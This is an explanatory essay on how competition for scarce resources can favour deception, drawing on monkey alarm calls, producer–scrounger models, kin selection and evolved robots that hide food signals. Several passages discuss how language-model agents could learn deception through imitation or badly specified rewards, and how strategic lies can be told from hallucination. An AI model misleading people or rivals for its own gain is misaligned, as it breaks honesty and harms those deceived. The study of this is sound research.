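# Why competition for scarce resources can favour deception among learning agents

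## The argument and the terms it uses

Animals, robots and software agents that compete for food, shelter or another limited resource sometimes mislead one another. In Iguazú National Park in Argentina, a low-ranking tufted capuchin monkey will occasionally give a false alarm call, warning of a predator on the ground, while its group is eating bananas. Sometimes the others jump off the feeding platform, and the caller takes the fruit.

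Wheeler, in *Monkeys crying wolf?* (2009), read these calls as a way for weaker animals to get at food that stronger ones would otherwise keep. The general explanation behind that reading is that competition can make it profitable to keep a rival ignorant or mistaken. It applies to monkeys, to simulated robots and to language models, because it assumes very little about what goes on inside the agent. Set out as premises, it runs:

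1. The resource cannot serve everyone who seeks it, or cannot serve them all at once.
2. One agent knows something that its rivals do not: where the food is, say, or that there is no predator.
3. What that agent does affects what its rivals learn.
4. The rivals' ignorance or error leaves more for that agent.
5. Selection or learning retains behaviour that pays.
6. The rivals cannot fully discount what they see and hear.

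If all six hold, behaviour that keeps rivals uninformed or misleads them will tend to spread through a population or become a habit in a single agent.

Any of the premises can fail. Where food is plentiful, the finder loses nothing when a rival arrives. Otherwise, its loss depends on how the two divide the food. If the rival can smell the fruit, the finder can't keep it secret. The sixth premise is the least obvious. If capuchins stopped reacting to alarm calls at mealtimes, false alarms would gain the caller nothing and the behaviour should die out. Wheeler guesses that they keep reacting because losing a piece of banana does little harm, while ignoring a predator may be fatal. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) make the general point that a high rate of unreliable signals can persist where ignoring a true signal does great harm and believing a false one does little.

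### Deception with and without intent

In ordinary speech, deception implies a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. A monkey is capable of this intentional deception only if it has some idea of what other monkeys believe. Functional deception is a weaker notion that covers any behaviour that leads a receiver (the agent that perceives the behaviour) to respond as if something false were true, to the benefit of the sender (the agent that produces it), whether or not the sender intends this.

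Most studies of animals and robots claim only functional deception, and Wheeler's reasons for doing so are fairly typical. A capuchin might give false alarms because it understands what its neighbours believe. But it might also have called once while feeding, seen the others leap away, eaten well, and learned to associate calling with food. Stress is another possible cause. Captive capuchins with chronically high levels of the stress hormone cortisol give these calls more often than calmer ones, and a subordinate that cannot get past bigger animals to a heap of bananas is likely to be stressed. An observer in the forest sees the same call and the same flight in each case.

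The question of intent hardly arises with simpler agents. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) gives the example of female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Few people would credit a firefly with intentions about a male's beliefs. Even fewer would credit the robots in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) with such intentions. Those robots evolved in simulation, and 33 artificial genes specified each one's controller.

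The functional claim is still hard to prove. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, use three criteria: the behaviour belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender produces it out of context so that the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's usual response benefits the sender. The second criterion is the hardest to establish because the researcher must know what the call normally means. Wang and colleagues concede that the "chuck" call they recorded may be a general alert or a sign of distress. If so, a monkey that makes this call while competing for maize is not giving false information.

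There is also the matter of honest mistakes. A capuchin that takes a log for a wild cat sends its neighbours running just as surely as one that has seen nothing. Artiga and Paternotte set out a widely used way of handling this, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It starts with a measure of the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q*:

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) )

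Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the message, and P(q | m) is its probability after the message. Suppose a feeding monkey puts the chance that a predator is nearby at 1 in 100 before an alarm and 1 in 2 after it. The alarm then carries log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits, in favour of a predator being nearby. A message misinforms when it raises the probability of a state that does not hold or lowers the probability of one that does. If no predator is nearby, those 5.6 bits are misinformation.

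A mistaken alarm misinforms exactly as much as a deceptive one, so for deception Skyrms also requires that messages of that type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

Artiga and Paternotte reject both additions, because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes lies that hurt the liar. They define deception by function instead of benefit. A trait or behaviour is deceptive if it exists because it causes misinformation, and if it does in fact cause some. Alarm calls exist because they have been right about predators often enough, so the monkey that misjudged the log made an error. The two definitions will rarely give different results for contests over food, since the argument only concerns senders that gain from a rival's mistake. Artiga and Paternotte had found no real case outside humans in which deception helped its target or harmed the deceiver, and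 they relied on invented ones.

For AI systems the case for a functional definition is mostly practical. Some researchers treat the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers as evidence of what the model believes and intends. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, regard it as uncertain whether such text reflects genuine intention, and they define deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive, on their account, if three things hold:

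- the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- the action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes;
- that belief differs from the sender's own.

The last condition is a little awkward in a definition meant to avoid questions about mental states, because it assumes that the system has a belief to differ from.

Their way of telling deception from hallucination is more useful for experiments. Hallucination is the tendency of language models to produce false statements through ignorance or faulty training. A false statement looks strategic if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, if it recurs in similar situations, and if it demonstrably changes what the receiver does. In a contest over resources, an experimenter can test the first condition directly by changing how much a false statement benefits the system and seeing whether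 that changes how often the system makes it.

### Withholding and misdirection

An agent that has found food can profit from a rival's ignorance by withholding, which means giving less information than it could. A monkey withholds when it finds fruit and doesn't give the call its species normally gives over food. Misdirection is more active. The agent sends a rival to the wrong place, or away from the right one, as the capuchin does with its false alarm.

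The same animal may both withhold information and misdirect. In *Withholding information in semifree-ranging Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana)*, Ducoing and Thierry (2003) let one macaque see where an experimenter hid food, then released it to search alone or with a partner. Subordinates whose partner strongly dominated them stopped when the partner was watching, which withholds the location, and sometimes set off in a wrong direction, which misdirects the partner.

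Researchers disagree about whether withholding information is deception. Hauser (1992), in *Costs of deception*, counts it as deception and expects it to be more common than giving false information, because a silent cheat is harder to catch. Wheeler reports an objection from other researchers of animal communication, who argue that a food call is a favour to the group and that an animal does not cheat anyone by failing to do a favour.

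Philosophers have had much the same argument about people. Some speak of "negative deception" when one person prevents another from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding a page of the newspaper. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that ignorance differs from error, as having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from being sure it is Riga. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs and treats withholding information as something distinct. Artiga and Paternotte include the failure to acquire information in their definition, and Chen and colleagues count "strategic silence" as one way an AI system can deceive.

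Much of this disagreement seems to disappear once we ask what the rival expected to hear. Artiga and Paternotte mention that silence can itself count as a signal, and Skyrms's measure can be used to calculate how much it misleads. Suppose a tree has fruit half the time, a monkey who finds fruit there calls four times out of five, and no monkey calls at an empty tree. A companion who hears nothing should lower its estimate that there is fruit from 1/2 to 1/6. If there is fruit after all, silence has moved the estimate the wrong way by about 1.6 bits, misleading the companion much as a false statement would. In a species that never calls over food, silence leaves the estimate at 1/2, so the companion is uninformed but not misled.

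Whether a silent finder deceives depends partly on how often finders announce what they find, so researchers have to measure that rate before they can call the silence deception. Where they have not, "withholding" is the safer term.

### Cues and signals

Agents can give away information without communicating. A monkey that sees a crowd of monkeys in one tree can guess that the tree has fruit. The crowd is a cue, meaning information that behaviour gives away without having been shaped to do so. A food call is a signal, meaning behaviour that selection or learning has shaped because of its effect on those who perceive it.

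Some definitions of "signal" are stricter. Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, uses the word only when both the action and the reaction are designed for the purpose, and classes other cases as cues or coercion. Under such a definition, much deception involves no signal. Artiga and Paternotte give the example of a cichlid fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead until small scavengers come close enough for it to attack.

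The distinction matters here because an agent may have to act to avoid giving information away. In the experiment by Mitri and colleagues, robots scored points by staying near a food source, and each could emit blue light that the others could see. In one version, the light came on at random, outside the robots' control. Once the robots had evolved to find the food and stay beside it, their gathering made blue light more common there than elsewhere, and other robots evolved to head towards it. When Mitri and colleagues let the use of the light evolve as well, selection favoured robots that lit up less near the food. Selection can act on a cue that harms its producer, and one possible result is a signal that carries little information.

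Competition can favour concealment even in plants. Plants that share a fungal network may be able to detect when herbivores are attacking a neighbour. In the mathematical model of *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, selection can favour plants that suppress the evidence of an attack on themselves, because a warning would help competing neighbours defend themselves. This happens when the plants compete locally and are not close relatives. Complete suppression is unlikely in many situations under the model, because an attacked plant gives off many cues, and hiding all of them may be impossible or do the plant more harm than good.

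### Scarcity and contestability

Scarcity means there is too little of a resource to meet the needs of all the agents seeking it. Contestability is the extent to which one agent's access to the resource can exclude another's, and it depends on layout as well as amount.

If ten hungry monkeys could each eat five pieces of banana but have only twenty pieces between them, the food is scarce however it is arranged. A dominant monkey can guard all twenty pieces if they lie on one platform, but not if they are spread over six platforms at least fifteen metres apart. Spreading the food out makes it less contestable without changing the amount. Food can also be contestable without being scarce, as when one monkey can block the others from a pile big enough for everyone.

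Wheeler's experiment is unusual in varying both the quantity of food and how clumped it was, with between two and thirty bananas on between one and six platforms. False alarms were more common when the food was more clumped, but showed no significant relation to its quantity. In the robot experiment, the food never ran out, and a robot that had reached it could stay and score until the trial ended. Space was limited, however, because at most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. Wang and colleagues could not measure the intensity of competition directly, so they used proxies such as winter, bad weather and the number of family units at the feeding site. Some of these relate to the food supply and others to how crowded the site was.

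Showing that rivals mislead each other when they compete therefore does not establish what would happen if the food supply shrank. A severe shortage could plausibly sometimes reduce deception, for example because a few scattered fruit would not make it worthwhile to clear a platform.

### How an agent comes to deceive

The premise that selection or learning retains what pays covers processes that work quite differently, and language models add a complication of their own.

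Evolution works over generations. Mitri and colleagues took the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores, mutated and recombined their genomes, and built the next generation from the result. A robot whose genes made it slightly dimmer near the food drew fewer competitors, scored a little higher on average and left more descendants. The population therefore became less informative without any robot having to learn.

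Learning happens within one lifetime, as when a capuchin calls by chance, eats well as a result and calls again. Artificial agents can learn in a similar way through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour during a training run to obtain more of a numerical reward. If the reward depends on reaching a resource before others do, and a message happens to send a rival elsewhere, the reward goes up and training makes that message more likely. This can happen even if the designer did not intend it. Chen and colleagues list badly specified rewards among the sources of deception in AI systems.

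A large language model can learn deceptive strategies before it ever competes for resources, because it first learns by predicting human-written text, which includes many accounts of bluffs, false trails and hidden supplies. Chen and colleagues name imitation of training data as a source of deceptive tendencies, alongside faulty rewards and goals that generalise badly. A model playing a character in a survival game may lie about where the water is because the situation resembles stories it learned from, even if lying has never gained it any water. Further training by reward can then strengthen or weaken the habit, so imitation and reward can both influence whether the model deceives.

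This makes a lie from a language-model agent harder to interpret than a robot dimming its light near food. The robots began with random genes and random behaviour, so the pattern in their lights came from selection in the arena. With a language model, a shortage may only bring out behaviour the model was already capable of. An experimenter who runs an already trained model through a scarce and a plentiful version of the same game learns what behaviour each situation elicits. To find out whether competition produced that behaviour, the experimenter would have to train agents on the contest itself and compare them with agents without that training.

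## When a rival's knowledge costs the finder food

An animal that has found food gains from a rival's ignorance only if it would eat less with the rival there. How much less depends on how crowded the food is, which a small model can illustrate. The model and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a patch of food has room for K animals at once. If n animals turn up they take turns, so each one feeds for this share of the time:

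min(1, K/n)

Ten animals at a patch with room for two therefore each feed 20% of the time. Now suppose one of them drives five others away permanently, say with a false alarm. Five remain, including the deceiver.

| Places at the patch (K) | Share with ten present | Share with five present | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
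| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gain from lying rises as the number of places falls from ten to five, then shrinks below five, so scarcer food doesn't necessarily mean more deception. With ten places, nobody is in the deceiver's way even without the lie. When there are only two, the five agents that stay behind still have to share them, so the deceiver spends most of its time waiting even though the lie worked.

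The number of feeding places at which a deceiver gains most depends on how many rivals it can send away. If it can send away d of n animals, its gain is largest when K = n − d, and that gain is d/n. In a group of ten, a deceiver that can send away only one companion does best at a patch with nine places, where it gains 0.1. One that can send away all nine does best at a patch with a single place, where it gains 0.9, so for that animal a worse shortage does make lying more worthwhile. Scarcity may therefore affect the gain from an alarm call that everyone hears quite differently from the gain from a trick played on one companion.

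Real groups rarely take turns so fairly. If the two strongest of the ten animals fill a two-place patch, the third-strongest can feed once either of them leaves, but the weakest gets nothing until eight others have gone.

### When a little more food decides survival

So far each extra minute of feeding has counted the same. Suppose instead that an animal must feed for at least 0.3 of the time to survive, and that feeding longer brings no further benefit. At the patch with two places, lying raises the deceiver's share of time spent feeding from 0.2 to 0.4, so it survives when it otherwise would have died. With five or eight places it would survive without lying, so the lie has no value, even though lying wins the most extra food at the five-place patch.

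The reversal has a limit. With a single place, lying raises the deceiver's share from 0.1 to 0.2, but the deceiver starves whether it lies or not.

A threshold also changes which risks are worth taking. Poethke and Liebig note that models of risk-sensitive foraging generally predict that animals will be cautious when their average intake is above what they need to survive. An animal below that level may do better to gamble. Suppose the lie works half the time and takes up 0.1 of the deceiver's feeding time whether or not it works. At the two-place patch, the deceiver ends up with 0.3 if the lie works and 0.1 if it fails. The average is 0.2, the same as without lying, but the deceiver's chance of survival rises from zero to one half.

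Most animals presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, with extra food helping a lot at first and less later. To predict whether a shortage will encourage deception, a researcher therefore needs to know both the size of the food supply and how much extra food helps the animal or, with artificial agents, how the designer scores it.

### Who else gains from a lie

When a deceiver clears five rivals from the five-place patch, the four other animals that stay go from 0.5 to 1 along with the deceiver. If lying takes 0.1 from the deceiver, it finishes with 0.9 and its neighbours with 1. Each animal would therefore rather another told the lie, and if they all wait, nobody tells it. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it.

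Evolved robots have faced a similar problem with a different kind of shared benefit. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots that could push tokens to a wall. A small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it. A large token took at least two robots to push and rewarded every member of the group equally, whether or not it had helped. Unrelated robots evolved towards pushing the small tokens, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. A lie that disadvantages the liar but empties a patch resembles a large token because others share the benefit without helping, although one animal can tell the lie alone.

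Silence also benefits everyone at the patch, and it usually takes little effort. But every animal that knows about the food has to keep quiet, because a single call can reveal it to rivals.

How much free-riding matters depends on whom the deceiver competes with. Suppose the ten animals are the whole population and only the two best fed will breed. The deceiver, with 0.9, ranks behind its four free-riding neighbours and leaves no offspring, even though it ate almost twice as much as it would have without lying. In a large population, those four neighbours hardly matter. Mitri and colleagues bred from the best 200 of 1,000 robots, so four free-riders in one group could take at most four of the 200 places. Their robots also lost nothing by emitting light, which removes most of the problem.

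Selection on relative success can also favour a lie that gains the liar no food. In the patch with room for all ten animals, again with two breeding places, each has a 1 in 5 chance of breeding if all eat equally well. If one sends five others away hungry without harming itself, five well-fed animals compete for the two places and its chance rises to 2 in 5. In a population of 1,000 with 200 breeding places, the same trick would raise its chance from 0.2 to only about 0.201. Small, closed contests therefore make it worthwhile to harm rivals even when doing so brings no food, but any harm the lie does to the deceiver also reduces its chance of breeding more than it would in a large population.

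### How rivals find out

Rivals often learn about food from cues alone, because a finder has to stop and eat where others can see it. Biologists call what rivals learn this way inadvertent social information.

Much of the research on how much the finder loses this way uses the producer–scrounger game. In 1981, Barnard and Sibly described flocks of house sparrows in which some birds searched for food and others copied them, and Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy (1990) adopted their terms. Producers look for food, while scroungers watch the producers and join them when they find some. Scroungers do well when rare but badly when common, so a group should settle at a mixture in which both tactics do equally well.

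The crucial quantity is how much the finder eats before company arrives. Dubois and Richard‐Dionne (2020), in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding*, write F for the number of food items in a patch and *a* for the number that the finder eats first. The finder and the scroungers that join it then share the remaining F − a equally. In a group of G animals, with an average of k patches open to scroungers at any moment, the proportion of producers at equilibrium is

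p* = a/F + k/G

Suppose 20 birds feed on patches of ten seeds, one patch at a time, and the finder of each patch eats two seeds before the others arrive. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so five birds search and 15 watch. The finder shares the remaining eight seeds equally with the 15 watchers, which brings its total to 2.5 seeds. If it could have eaten the whole patch undisturbed, it has lost three quarters of its food to the watchers.

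If the same food comes in patches of five seeds and nothing else changes, nine birds search and 11 watch. A finder keeps 2.25 of the five seeds, so it loses 55% of the patch instead of 75%. A finder therefore has more to gain from hiding clumped food than scattered food, even when the total is the same. That fits Wheeler's observation that capuchins gave more false alarms when the bananas were clumped.

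Scarcity affects the formula through k. When patches are few or hard to find, fewer are open at once and a larger share of the group scrounges. Kurvers, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2012), in *The Effect of Exploration on the Use of Producer-Scrounger Tactics*, similarly found that a low density of patches favoured scroungers that explored slowly in simulated evolution. A finder in a poor habitat may therefore have more animals watching it. Neither result shows that finders would evolve to hide their food. In Dubois and Richard‐Dionne's model, scroungers notice every discovery, so producers cannot hide one.

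Experiments support some of the game's predictions. In *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks*, Giraldeau, Soos and Beauchamp (1994) gave spice finches a board of 42 covered wells, eight of which held ten seeds each. Some birds, the producers, had learned to flip the lids off. The others, the scroungers, could feed only where another bird had opened a well. As the game predicts, scroungers ate less in a flock of mostly scroungers than in one of mostly producers. However, they never did better than the producers, even when scroungers were rare.

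In a second experiment the lids were nearly three times as heavy, and the trained birds opened 34% of the wells they fed from, compared with 45% under the light lids. A finch that opened a well ate less than half of its ten seeds on average in both cases, 3.3 under the light lids and 4.5 under the heavy ones.

Barnard and Sibly's sparrows fit the game less well. When scroungers were common, they fed faster than the producers, the opposite of the prediction, and individual birds didn't change tactics when the mix of producers and scroungers changed. Giraldeau and colleagues suggest that several patches may have been open at once, so a scrounger could use only some of them.

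Some animals can search for food and watch for others' finds at the same time. *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, a study of coho salmon, distinguishes this "information-sharing" arrangement from the producer–scrounger game, because scrounging leaves the group's total success unchanged when animals can do both. A finder can recover the food it loses at its own patch by joining other animals at theirs. It still has a reason to hide its finds, since an animal that joins others' meals while hiding its own does better than one that shares.

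### Hiding, lying, fighting or leaving

Deception is favoured only if it does better than other ways of dealing with a crowd. In the earlier example of a five-place patch with ten animals, doing nothing yields 0.5. A lie that works half the time yields 0.65 on average, after subtracting the 0.1 lost by telling it.

The finder can do better than that by keeping quiet, if it starts early enough. If its silence stops four of the nine rivals from finding the patch, six animals share five places and each feeds 83% of the time. But silence doesn't remove rivals that have already arrived, and eating reveals the food anyway. Misdirection can send away rivals that are already there, for as long as they believe it.

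Strong animals gain more from fighting than weak ones. Suppose the winner of a fight keeps a place permanently, the loser gets nothing, and fighting takes up 0.1 of an animal's feeding time on average. An animal that wins nine fights in ten can expect to feed for 0.8 of the time. One that wins three in ten can expect only 0.2 and would be better off lying. On these made-up numbers, strong animals should fight and weak ones should deceive. Wheeler interpreted the false alarms of low-ranking capuchins in this way.

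A fight also gives information to onlookers. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) models animals that watch each other's contests, then pick fights with rivals they have seen lose and avoid those they have seen win. Among these animals, the loser of a fight over food misses the meal and is also more likely to be attacked again.

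The weaker animal can also leave. If another patch offers 0.8 after accounting for the journey, the animal should go there instead of lying. In a general shortage, the next patch might offer 0.2, or there might not be one. Lying then becomes the animal's best choice, even though it wins no more food than before, because the honest alternative has become worse. Scarcity seems more likely to lead to deception this way than by increasing the gain from the lie itself, but a model of a single patch leaves out this possibility.

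### When it pays to call others

Many animals announce food, partly because company makes them safer. Hillemann, Cole and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diurnal variation in the production of vocal information about food* that a lone bird halves its risk from predators by attracting one companion. In a group of ten, an extra bird lowers each member's risk only from 1/10 to 1/11, while competition for the food keeps growing. Birds should therefore call when they are alone and stop as the flock gets bigger.

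Recordings at 18 feeders in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, fit this. Tits called less as the day went on and the flocks grew. To test whether other birds had stopped responding to the calls, Hillemann and colleagues played recorded calls at other feeders in the morning and the afternoon. At both times, birds found those feeders sooner and came in larger numbers than at silent ones, which suggests that the callers had changed rather than the listeners. The evidence is still indirect, because flock size increased with time of day and nobody has shown that these species have a call specifically for food.

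Elgar (1986), in *The establishment of foraging flocks in house sparrows*, varied the danger more directly by moving a feeder around a roof in Cambridge. Sparrows arriving alone perched on a parapet and often chirruped before going down to feed. They chirruped least when the feeder was beside the parapet and far from the human observer, and there they were as likely to feed alone as in company. At the three riskier positions, 85% of the birds that nobody joined left without eating, so a sparrow there usually had to share the seed to get any.

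Sparrows also chirruped faster on colder days, when they need more energy, though the correlation was weak. Elgar kept the feeder full, and greater need made the birds slightly more willing to call others to it. He had found earlier that sparrows don't try to gather a flock when the food can't be divided.

Company can also help an animal find food or keep track of it. *Patch depletion, niche structuring and the evolution of co-operative foraging* (van der Post and Semmann, 2011) describes simulations in which grouping evolved and raised food intake where patches were too large for one animal to perceive as a whole. *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (Torney, Berdahl and Couzin, 2011) simulates food that drifts and breaks up in a turbulent flow, as a swarm of insects does in wind. A forager that signals attracts others. When it later loses the food,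 some of those neighbours may still be there, and their signals lead it back.

In Torney and colleagues' model, signalling was stable among foragers that were not kin, even though it put the signaller at a disadvantage, provided that the food was sparse and short-lived but locally plentiful. Food that is scarce across a landscape can therefore still favour honesty if each patch holds more than its visitors can eat. The model assumes this condition, because its foragers neither use up the food nor get in each other's way. Adding crowding might well change the result.

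### Food calls between relatives

An animal may also do well, in evolutionary terms, by calling to relatives at its own expense. Hamilton's rule gives the condition. Natural selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the one it helps, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a call costs the finder 0.1 of its feeding time and brings a relative to an empty place, where it feeds all the time instead of the 0.6 it would have managed elsewhere. Then c is 0.1, b is 0.4, and selection favours the call if r is above 0.25. It should call a full sibling (r = 0.5) but not a cousin (r = 0.125).

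Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, checked the rule with simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up to be split among the other seven robots in its group. The experiment combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and ran 20 populations for each combination. After 500 generations, sharing was common when r was greater than c/b and rare when it was lower. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half.

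Such clean tests are rare outside simulations. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that Hamilton's rule has rarely been tested in cooperatively breeding vertebrates, which is partly why its usefulness is still questioned. Waibel and colleagues could set exact values for b and c because the cost of sharing one item did not depend on how much the others shared.

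The cost of calling another animal to food depends on how many are already there. Suppose five animals fill a five-place patch and one of them calls a sixth that would otherwise go hungry. Each share drops from 1 to 5/6, so the caller loses 1/6 and the newcomer gains 5/6. Counting only those two, the call looks worthwhile for any relatedness r above 1/5. But the other four animals also lose 1/6 each. If they are all as closely related to the caller as the newcomer is, the net benefit to its relatives is 5/6 − 4/6, or 1/6. That equals the caller's loss, so r would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. At a full patch the call only moves food from one relative to another, and selection wouldn't favour it even among clones. While there are still empty places, the newcomer takes nothing from anyone, and the only cost is that of the call itself.

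## Robots that evolved to mislead each other about food

If these calculations are right about kinship and crowding, unrelated agents that compete individually should keep food to themselves, and clones should advertise it. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred simulated robots under both conditions and two mixed ones.

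Ten robots started each trial at random positions in a square arena three metres wide. Two objects glowed red near opposite corners, one food and the other poison. A robot could see both from anywhere, but could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot had two tracks, a 360-degree camera, and a ring around its body that could glow blue. Every 50 milliseconds, it gained a point if it was on the food's disc and lost one if it was on the poison's. A trial lasted a minute, or 1,200 of these steps, and each group went through ten trials.

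A robot that had visited neither object therefore saw two identical red lights, and from a distance only the other robots' blue lights could give it a clue about which was which.

The controller was a very simple neural network, with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. Two inputs detected food and poison beneath the robot, and the other eight measured the amount of red and blue in each quarter of the camera image. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched on the blue ring of light whenever the weighted sum of the inputs was above zero. A separate gene set each of the 30 weights, so a mutation that made the weight between the food input and the light strongly negative could be enough to make a robot turn off its light when it reached food. After a robot left the paper, the food and poison inputs faded by 5% per step, halving in about 0.7 seconds. The controller had no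 other memory and no way to represent what another robot knew.

### Four ways of choosing parents

Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 100 ten-robot colonies for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. They varied the relatedness (r) of robots within a colony and how parents were selected. A colony consisted either of ten clones (r = 1) or of ten robots drawn at random from the new generation (r = 0). The parents were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 robots in the 20 best colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times. For comparison, they also evolved colonies under the same four schemes with the robots' blue lights disabled.

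| Colony members | Parents | Where robots tended to glow | Colony score compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

The comparison with disabled lights matters because the four schemes gave different scores even when no robot could signal. Some ways of choosing parents produce good foragers more efficiently than others.

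Clones bred from the best colonies glowed near the food and approached blue light in 12 of the 20 runs. In the other eight they glowed near the poison, and in seven of those they steered away from blue light. Both systems are honest, but robots that glowed at the food scored about 30% higher. A robot can glow for as long as it feeds, but one that stays at the poison to warn others loses a point at every step. Robots in the two mixed treatments warned others much less often. In populations that signalled poison, clones bred from the best colonies glowed 82% of the time they detected it, compared with 18% for clones bred by individual score and 24% for unrelated robots bred by colony.

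Robots in the first three rows of the table have a reason to send signals that help others. By Hamilton's rule, a clone gains by helping copies of itself. A robot whose colony must rank in the top 20 gains when its neighbours eat, whether or not they are related. Unrelated robots bred by individual score have neither reason to help, and in all 20 runs they tended to glow when far from the food.

In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots still tended to approach blue light, although the tendency weakened over the last 200 generations. Floreano and colleagues did not expect this, because robots should learn over generations to avoid blue light if it marks places without food. The robots' colonies also did worse than colonies without lights, by 4.7% according to a later analysis by Mitri. Colonies in the three other treatments did between 7% and 17% better.

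Floreano and colleagues also loaded genomes evolved in simulation into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had, so the attraction to blue light is not obviously a quirk of the software. The researchers suspected that this attraction began in the first generations, when robots glowed at random and the light was brightest where the most robots had gathered.

### How a crowd gave the food away

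Mitri and colleagues tested that suspicion in 2009, using almost the same controller and choosing which robots to breed by their individual scores, with unrelated robots in each group. In the version with random lights, each robot was lit half the time, and the light from robots crowded around the food soon became a cue to its location.

From the third generation, blue light was significantly more intense around the food than in the rest of the arena. From the tenth generation, robots steered towards the blue light.

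To measure how much this cue gave away, Mitri and colleagues recorded what each robot saw on its way to the food. At every step they ranked the four quarters of its view from the most blue to the least, and noted which quarter contained the food. This gives four proportions. The first, p₁, is the share of steps in which the food lay in the bluest quarter, and p₄ is the share in which it lay in the least blue. The uncertainty about the food's direction is then the Shannon entropy:

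H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Uncertainty is greatest when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter, which gives Hmax = ln 4, or about 1.39. The information index compares the actual uncertainty with that maximum:

I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

An index of 0 means that blue light gives no information about where the food is, and an index of 1 means that it fully reveals the food's location.

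Suppose the food lies in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. H is then 1.22, and I is (1.39 − 1.22)/1.39, or about 0.12. Even with an index this low, a robot that always headed for the bluest quarter would be right about twice as often as one that guessed. The index falls faster than this advantage. If the food lay in the bluest quarter 38.5% of the time, half as far above chance, I would drop to about 0.03.

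The index measures how predictable the food's direction is, so it would also equal 1 if the food always lay in the *least* blue quarter. Robots that went completely dark at the food but kept glowing elsewhere could therefore still reveal it, because rivals could learn to avoid the light. The light would conceal the food fully only if it were unrelated to the food's location.

Next, Mitri and colleagues let the genes control the lights. For the first three generations, the robots still glowed about half the time everywhere. As they got better at finding food, the index climbed to 0.12 at generation 16, the level in the worked example. Selection then favoured robots that glowed less, especially near the food. The index fell steadily until generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were much less likely to glow beside the food than beside the poison.

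Robots became more strongly attracted to blue light until generation 36, about 20 generations after the light had started to become a less reliable guide to food. The attraction then declined until about generation 200. In the experiment with random lights, attraction kept rising, which is good evidence that the robots' dimming of their own lights caused the decline.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

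Selection did not finish the job. Even at generation 500 the light carried a little information, and robots were still slightly attracted to it.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by arguing that selection against glowing at the food weakens as glowing there becomes rarer. Glowing at the food harms a robot only if others see the light and come. While blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it readily, and a robot that glows there is at a large disadvantage. As more robots stop glowing there, the light becomes a worse guide, robots follow it less, and one that still glows attracts hardly any others.

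The mutation rate, meanwhile, stayed constant. Each genome had 264 bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping, so a new robot carried about 2.6 new mutations on average. Some of these would make it glow near food. The population settled after 50 to 100 generations, when mutation was adding such robots about as fast as selection removed them.

If selection on the lights had become that weak, robots should have differed widely in how they used them, and they did. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never glowed near the food, while 11.2% glowed there more than half the time. On average, robots glowed there 13% of the time, but few can have been close to that figure. Robots also differed in how they responded to blue light. About a third steered away from it, and slightly more than a third were over twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

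The direct evidence that selection weakened is thinner. Mitri and colleagues checked whether selection against glowing near food was stronger in generations whose robots were more attracted to blue light. The correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

The researchers also tested the role of mutation by cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold, along with the rate at which parents' genomes recombined, from generation 250 onwards. Robots then glowed near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The information index did not fall, though, because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better. More of them gathered at the food, which offset the drop in how often each one glowed there.

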